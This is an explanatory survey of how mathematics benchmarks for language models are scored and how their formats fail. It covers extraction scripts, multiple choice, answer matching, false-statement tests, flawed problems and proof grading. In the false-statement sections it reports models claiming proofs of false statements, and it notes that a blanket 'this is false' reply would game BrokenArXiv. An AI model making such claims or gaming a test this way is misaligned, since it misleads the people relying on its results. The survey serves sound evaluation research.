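The script used to extract a model's answers can change its score a great deal. *Finding Answers in Thought Matters* (Jo, Lee and colleagues, 2025) applied several scripts to Qwen3-32B's responses on MMLU-Pro. The score ranged from 15.3% with a script that accepted only a few set phrases to 72.1% with the one made for MMLU-Pro. That range exaggerates the problem, because some of the scripts looked only for the letters A to D and MMLU-Pro has up to ten options.

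Their results on MMLU, which has four options, are a fairer guide. When they showed each model its own reasoning again and asked it to state the answer, scores were 1 to 5 points higher than with the best script. Most of the gain probably came from reading the answers more accurately, not from a second chance to solve the problem, because a model with only 0.6 billion parameters did nearly as well at stating Qwen3-32B's answers.

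Recent studies usually find few responses without a usable answer. *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (2026) covers 345,600 responses to a multilingual version of MMLU. Its script found no answer letter in 1.5% of the responses (at most 4.2% for any one model) and counted those as wrong. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), on statistics exams, reports no usable response from Gemini 2.0 on 20.5% of the questions, but very few such failures for the best models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1.

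A required format may still lower scores on very hard questions. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the same whether it answered freely or in JSON, a rigid data format, but that models lost points when a task was near the limit of their ability. Research mathematics is near that limit for most models.

When a model doesn't box its choice, LiveMathematicianBench takes the last standalone capital letter from A to E in the response as the answer. This is risky in mathematics because those letters can also name mathematical objects. For example, an unboxed response ending with "so the first bound holds for every set E" is scored as E, even if the model meant another option.

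### How strict should a proof be?

When the options are proofs, a model can lose points by being too strict. Peng and colleagues noticed that some models reject a proof for the slightest ambiguity, while others dismiss real mistakes as typos. This is one reason AlgGeoTest tells models that exactly two of the six statements are correct. A model that finds fault with all six can then still pick the two best.

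This works only if every original proof is better than every altered one, and a published item makes that doubtful. One of its proofs, marked correct, concerns maps f from X to Y. For ordinary sets, the result is that f never sends two different elements to the same place if and only if X "is" the set of pairs that f sends to the same place. In one direction, the proof assumes only that this set of pairs is isomorphic to X, which for sets means that the pairs can be matched one to one with the elements of X.

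Read literally, the assumption is too weak. Suppose f sends every whole number to a single point. Then all pairs of whole numbers qualify, and there are as many of these pairs as there are whole numbers, so the assumption holds even though f is not one-to-one. The proof needs the matching that pairs each x with (x, x), and most mathematicians would take this as understood.

The same item includes the altered "locally Noetherian" proof, which is marked incorrect. Deleting one word repairs this proof, and adding one phrase repairs the other. A model that judges proofs strictly has to guess which of the two gaps the test maker considers harmless.

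The experts who audited the test attributed some wrong answers to a "hallucinated belief" that a valid proof was inconsistent. Some of the models that gave those answers may have applied a stricter standard than the experts did. The item about charged particles has the same problem, though it involves no proof, because a strict reader will count two potentials that differ by a constant as different solutions.

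### Why filter at all?

Items that every model solves don't help rank the models. Land and Bikel dropped 1,685 items, 8% of their collection, because all the chatbots gave the same answer. Eleven models scored between 87.8% and 99.2% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and between 7.7% and 61.4% on AlgGeoTest. If a test can include only a few hundred items, it makes sense to choose ones that some models solve and others don't.

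This is a good reason to remove items that every model solves, but a weaker reason to remove every item that one particular model solves. Items that one model solves and another misses are useful for comparing models. A fairer filter would use several models from different developers and drop an item only if all of them solve it. This would still raise the share of items with wrong answer keys, so the keys would need another check afterwards. In the example with 1,000 candidates, checking the 425 remaining items would be enough, because errors in the removed items no longer matter.

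Test makers can also make a filtered score much easier to interpret by publishing the name and settings of the filtering model, the number of items removed at each stage and, most usefully, each model's score on the full pool before filtering, or on a random sample if the full pool is too expensive. Without this information, readers can't tell whether 43.5% means that a model fails at most research theorems or only at the ones selected for being difficult.

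Unreadable answers need a separate count. *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026), a multilingual test, calculates one score with a strict script and another with a more forgiving one, so readers can see how much the score depends on format. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026) sends unreadable answers to a model judge, leaves out any that remain unclear, and records how it marked each one. Leaving answers out can inflate a score if they come mostly from hard questions, so the number left out should appear next to the score.

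## Which other formats can still be marked by machine?

In an ordinary multiple-choice item, a model is given several versions of one theorem and told that exactly one is right. Many of the faults described so far come from one of these two features. Test makers have found formats that avoid them and still let software do most of the marking, but each has its own weakness.

### True statements from different theorems

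AlgGeoTest is still multiple-choice, but it takes each option from a different result. Test-takers therefore can't find the correct answer by looking for the option that the others are variations of, a strategy that often works in LiveMathematicianBench.

Peng and colleagues made two of the six statements in each question true, partly because their filter left about two altered statements for every original and this ratio uses nearly all of them. More than six proofs would also make a question very long.

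In one of the altered proofs that they print, the only change is to a single term. The theorem is about a sheaf, which attaches data to the regions of a space. Suppose that a piece of data s, defined on the whole space, is zero on a region U. If U contains all the "weakly associated points" of the sheaf (roughly, the points where nonzero data can be concentrated), then s is zero everywhere. The original proof has three steps:

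1. Take the part of the sheaf that s generates. Since s is zero on U, so is this part.
2. Any weakly associated point of this part would have to lie outside U. But it would also be a weakly associated point of the whole sheaf, and those all lie in U. So the part has none.
3. A nonzero sheaf of this kind always has at least one weakly associated point. The part is therefore zero, and so is s.

The altered proof replaces "weakly associated" with the narrower notion "associated". The first two steps still work, but the third fails, because without a finiteness condition a nonzero sheaf may have no associated points. To spot the error, a solver has to know what that step requires.

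Another printed statement is less convincing. The original defines a "strict normal crossings divisor" and allows the number r of pieces that meet at a point to be anything from 1 to the dimension d. The altered version requires r to be less than d. OpenAI's o3 accepted it as "self-consistent" and was marked wrong. But o3 was right that it is self-consistent, since a definition can't be false by itself. The altered definition is useless, because on a curve d is 1 and no r is allowed, but a model can reject it only by knowing or guessing what the usual definition is for.

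The altered statements may also be recognizable by their style. In a third printed example, the model that reversed an arrow in a proof also reworded two sentences and dropped a reference to a lemma. A classifier trained on many such statements might learn to detect this rewriting, much as another classifier learned to pick answers from the options alone.

The published AlgGeoTest scores date from 2025 and range from 7.7%, barely above chance, to 61.4%. Newer models have since replaced all the ones tested, and nobody seems to have published the newer models' scores, so it is unclear whether the test is still hard.

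### A short final answer

A model can't eliminate wrong options when none are given, but each question must come from a theorem with a single exact answer. Zhang and colleagues therefore left inequalities, asymptotic statements and existence theorems out of RealMath, along with results of the form "if A, then B" when other conditions also lead to B. One existence theorem they left out says that every convex body can be reshaped by a linear map so that its surface area, relative to its volume, is at most that of a simplex (the equivalent of a triangle in any dimension). The answer to whether such a map exists is simply yes, and the map that works differs from body to body.

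A bound can still be turned into a machine-marked question if it is the best possible, because the question can ask for the largest or smallest value. One question in MathArena's ArXivMath is about harmonic functions on a ball, whose value at each point is the average of the values around it. It asks for the largest area of the ball's surface on which both the function and its slope can be zero. A paper that had proved only some upper limit would not have given an exact value to ask for. A model could still guess, because the ball's surface has area 4π, which makes 0 and 4π obvious first guesses whatever the true answer is.

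RealMath gives the model the text of the paper up to the theorem. This supplies the definitions, but the result often appears in the introduction, so another model has to remove questions whose answers are given away by the text. Zhang and colleagues got 633 questions from more than 9,000 papers and rejected about 6% of the questions by hand. In 2025 the best model, o3, answered 49.1% of the mathematics questions correctly.

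*Riemann-Bench* (Garre, Knutsen and colleagues, 2026) uses a few very hard problems instead. Mathematicians wrote 25 problems from their own research, and two experts had to solve each one without seeing the solution. LiveMathematicianBench lacks this kind of review, which takes experts a lot of time. An expert estimated that the one problem the paper describes in detail would take 40 to 50 hours. In April 2026, seven models scored between 2% and 6%, averaged over 100 attempts at each problem. The problems are private, which keeps them out of training data but also prevents outsiders from checking them.

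Those scores are probably out of date. On the 100 questions of *Benchmarks in Leipzig*, the best model in May 2026 solved 44 in a single attempt, and the best in September solved 91. Part of the gain came from letting the September models search the web and run code.

ArXivMath avoids this aging by replacing its questions every month and retiring each edition after three months. Until the summer of 2026, a model wrote the questions from the abstracts of new papers. These became too easy for the leading models, so since August Dekoninck and colleagues have had the model read the whole paper and look especially for answers to questions that earlier papers had left open. Of the 57 questions in the August edition, 25 were of this kind. The models under test now work in their usual coding tools, with mathematical software but no internet access.

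The leading model, GPT-6.1 Sol, soon scored highly even on the harder questions, with 96.5% in August and 90.4% in October. In August it also labeled all its wrong answers as guesses, which is useful information for a mathematician that a boxed letter can't convey. Using a model to write the questions does not seem to distort the results much. Across 28 models, scores on ArXivMath correlate at 0.95 with scores on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, whose questions come from human experts.

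With short answers, the main cause of wrong marks is a wrong reference answer. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* notes that Epoch AI revised 135 of FrontierMath's 350 problems and removed 12 more, 42% in all, after an AI-assisted review. In the Leipzig collection, the authors corrected four answers after models had attempted the questions, three of them to the answer GPT-5.5 Pro had given. Such errors are easier to find with short answers than with multiple choice, because a strong model that disagrees with the reference gives a specific value that the question's author can check. On a multiple-choice item, the model can only choose another option, and the correct answer may not be listed.

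### Letting a model compare the answers

A program can compare two numbers, but the conclusion of a theorem may be several sentences long. In *answer matching*, the model under test answers without options, and a second model checks whether the response means the same as a reference answer. MathArena's judge works this way.

Chandak and colleagues tried other ways of marking in their experiment with a small model on the hardest MATH problems. A rule-based program supplied the correct marks, and the table shows how well each method agreed with them (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance level).

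| Method | Agreement |
| --- | --- |
| Answer matching by DeepSeek-V3 | 0.98 |
| Answer matching by Qwen3-1.7B | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3 as judge, without the reference answer | 0.72 |
| True-or-false verdict on each option separately | 0.43 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |

Giving the judge a reference answer matters far more than the judge's size. A judge with 1.7 billion parameters and the reference answer did better than a judge with 671 billion parameters and no reference answer.

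For questions with answers in words, the correct marks had to come from people, so Chandak and colleagues had responses to GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro marked by hand. The best matching models agreed with a human marker about as closely as two human markers agreed with each other. Multiple-choice marks again agreed much less with human marks. Matching cost no more in total than multiple choice, because models write longer responses when given options.

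These results cover only questions with one right answer that a reader can work out without seeing the options. More than half of the original questions failed this condition, and many research theorems would too. For example, if a theorem gives a bound, the matcher might mark a better bound than the paper's as wrong.

Long conclusions are a further problem because deciding whether two are equivalent may take mathematics. LiveMathematicianBench's pipeline missed such an equivalence in the Fibonacci item, and a matching model could make the same mistake. Chandak and colleagues also did not test whether a model can get credit from the matcher for a vague response or for giving several answers at once.

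### False statements and flawed problems

Another way to test a model is to ask it to prove a false statement. Any proof it claims to have found must be wrong, so the marker only has to check whether it claimed one. Unlike ordinary multiple-choice options, this format tests whether a model notices that a statement is false without being warned.

*BrokenMath* (Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev, 2026) did this with 501 problems from 2025 school competitions. One original problem was to find all functions that satisfy a certain equation, and the altered version was to prove that a nonzero one exists. A model that was given the solutions made the changes, and a medalist from the International Mathematical Olympiad revised or discarded the results. A second reviewer checked 100 of the altered statements and found one that might be true. Every model tested had tried to prove it, and may have been wrongly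 marked down for doing so.

The best model, GPT-5, "proved" 28.5% of the false statements, and DeepSeek-V3.1 "proved" 70.1%. Ability explains part of this. On proof problems, GPT-5 "proved" 20.8% of the false versions when it could solve the true version, and 47.2% when it could not.

MathArena's BrokenArXiv uses statements that research mathematics papers contradict. One of its August statements is that some noncommutative group with an odd number of elements has a commuting probability of exactly 1/17, meaning that two elements picked at random commute with that probability. At first, a model produced the statements by altering results from papers' abstracts. Since August 2026, BrokenArXiv has used only claims that a new paper refutes, such as a disproved conjecture. A model works out a refutation from the full paper and a person reviews it, though this check still relies on the paper being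 correct. LiveMathematicianBench has no such check for its distractors, so some true ones got through.

A response gets 0 points for claiming to prove the false statement and 1 for quietly proving something else. It gets 2 for openly changing the statement or admitting that the proof is incomplete or out of reach, and 3 for saying that the statement is false. If the changed statement also contradicts the paper, the response gets at most 1. These are the October scores, next to those for final answers:

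| Model | ArXivMath | BrokenArXiv |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 90.4% | 80.2% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 83.0% | 39.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 79.8% | 77.8% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 45.7% | 58.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 | 38.3% | 49.7% |

A model that always gave up would score 66.7%, higher than three of these five models scored. Gemini 4 Argon came second on final answers, but its score here is possible only if at least 40% of its responses got 0 or 1 point. The best models have almost stopped claiming to have proved false statements, which models did regularly when BrokenArXiv first appeared in March. In August, GPT-6 Astra made no such claim in any of its 168 responses. It called the statement false in 77 and said it could not prove it in the other 91. GPT-6.1 Sol made no such claims that month either.

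BrokenArXiv's format has the same flaw as LiveMathematicianBench's sentence about a stronger result. Every statement in BrokenArXiv is false, so a system that always replied "this is false" would score 100% without doing any mathematics. Mixing in true statements would prevent this, but then somebody would have to mark the proofs of the true ones or accept a simple true-or-false answer, which a guesser gets right half the time.

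A test can also ask models to find the flaw in a faulty problem. For *Soohak*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) collected new problems from mathematicians and kept 99 of those they rejected because of a contradiction, a missing assumption or the lack of a unique answer. A model gets credit only if it identifies the flaw, so a blanket refusal should earn nothing. GLM-5 scored highest with 49.5%, while GPT-5 got 43.1% and Qwen3-235B got 2.7%. Larger models and models that reasoned for longer did better on the sound problems, but not consistently on the flawed ones.

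These models are also out of date, and current ones may do much better, given the progress on BrokenArXiv. A harder problem for the format is that mathematicians don't always agree on what counts as a flaw, as with LiveMathematicianBench's item about charged particles.

### Proofs

None of these formats requires a valid proof, but the First Proof project does. It began with an informal set of ten questions. For its third batch, in October 2026, five systems had 24 hours to work on ten unpublished problems, and two or three referees read each submission. A blank scored zero, and a wrong proof could lose marks. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) points out that this penalty makes the time spent reading a wrong proof part of the evaluation.

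*Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that a system called ProofCouncil got nine problems right, GPT-6 Astra seven, and the other three systems four, three and none. Answers with small errors that are easy to repair counted as right. In the second batch, a few months earlier, the best system got six or seven of ten basically right, according to Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*. The problems and the marking rules changed between the batches, so the difference in scores does not measure progress.

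Testing five systems on ten problems in this way takes roughly a hundred referee reports, and the referees don't always agree. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) looked for proofs in the second batch whose marks were undisputed. It excluded one error-ridden system, which left about 30 proofs, and the referees agreed on only 16 of them. *IMProofBench* (2025), another test with research-level proofs, reports agreement of at least 80% between graders on half of the 18 questions that several people marked.

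Models can mark proofs very cheaply. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026), three inexpensive models each marked 435 proofs for a total of $2.74. Their agreement with experts was between 0.61 and 0.73, on a scale like the one above. The best of the three judges on one set of proofs was the worst on another, so a test maker can't choose a judge from its results on a single set. *QEDBench* (2026), which covers university-level proofs, found that some models marked too generously, raising the average mark by up to 0.36 on a scale where human graders gave the best model 0.91.

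Lean can check a formal proof without a judge. Claude Opus 5.5 leads MathArena's September edition of ArXivLean, proving 47.2% of 53 statements, ahead of Gemini 4 Argon with 39.6%. Dekoninck and colleagues say that models would score near zero if a person did not first select the statements with feasible proofs. A mathematician must also confirm that each formal statement says what the problem asks, as SiliconANGLE (2026) notes about a set of computer-checked solutions to open problems.

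### Comparing the formats

For exact values and best-possible bounds, a short answer now seems better than five options. Models can compare such answers reliably, and nobody has to write or check distractors. Options are still useful for theorems that have no single value to ask for. For these, the two-out-of-six format removes the easiest shortcuts, but it tests only whether a model can spot errors. Tests with false statements work best as a supplement, since they reveal overconfidence that the other scores don't show.

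| Format | Chance baseline | Theorems covered | Main source of wrong marks | Human effort |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Five options, one correct | 20% | most kinds of statement | true distractors and false keys | checking every option |
| Two true statements out of six | 6.7% | definitions, and theorems with written proofs | gaps that some readers accept and others don't | auditing every statement |
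| Short final answer | near 0%, but higher if the value is easy to guess | exact values and best-possible bounds | wrong reference answers | from a day per edition to a week or more per problem |
| Free response with answer matching | near 0% | results with one right conclusion | equivalent or better answers that differ from the reference | making each question specific enough |
| False statement to prove | 67% for always giving up, 100% for always objecting | refuted conjectures and altered theorems | statements that are true after all | reviewing each refutation |
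| Flawed problem | near 0% | problems with a missing or contradictory condition | disagreement about what counts as a flaw | identifying each flaw in advance |
| Written proof | near 0% | theorems with proofs of a few pages | referees who disagree and lenient model judges | two or three referees per proof |
| Lean proof | near 0% | concise statements with proofs feasible in Lean | errors in translating the statement | checking each translation |
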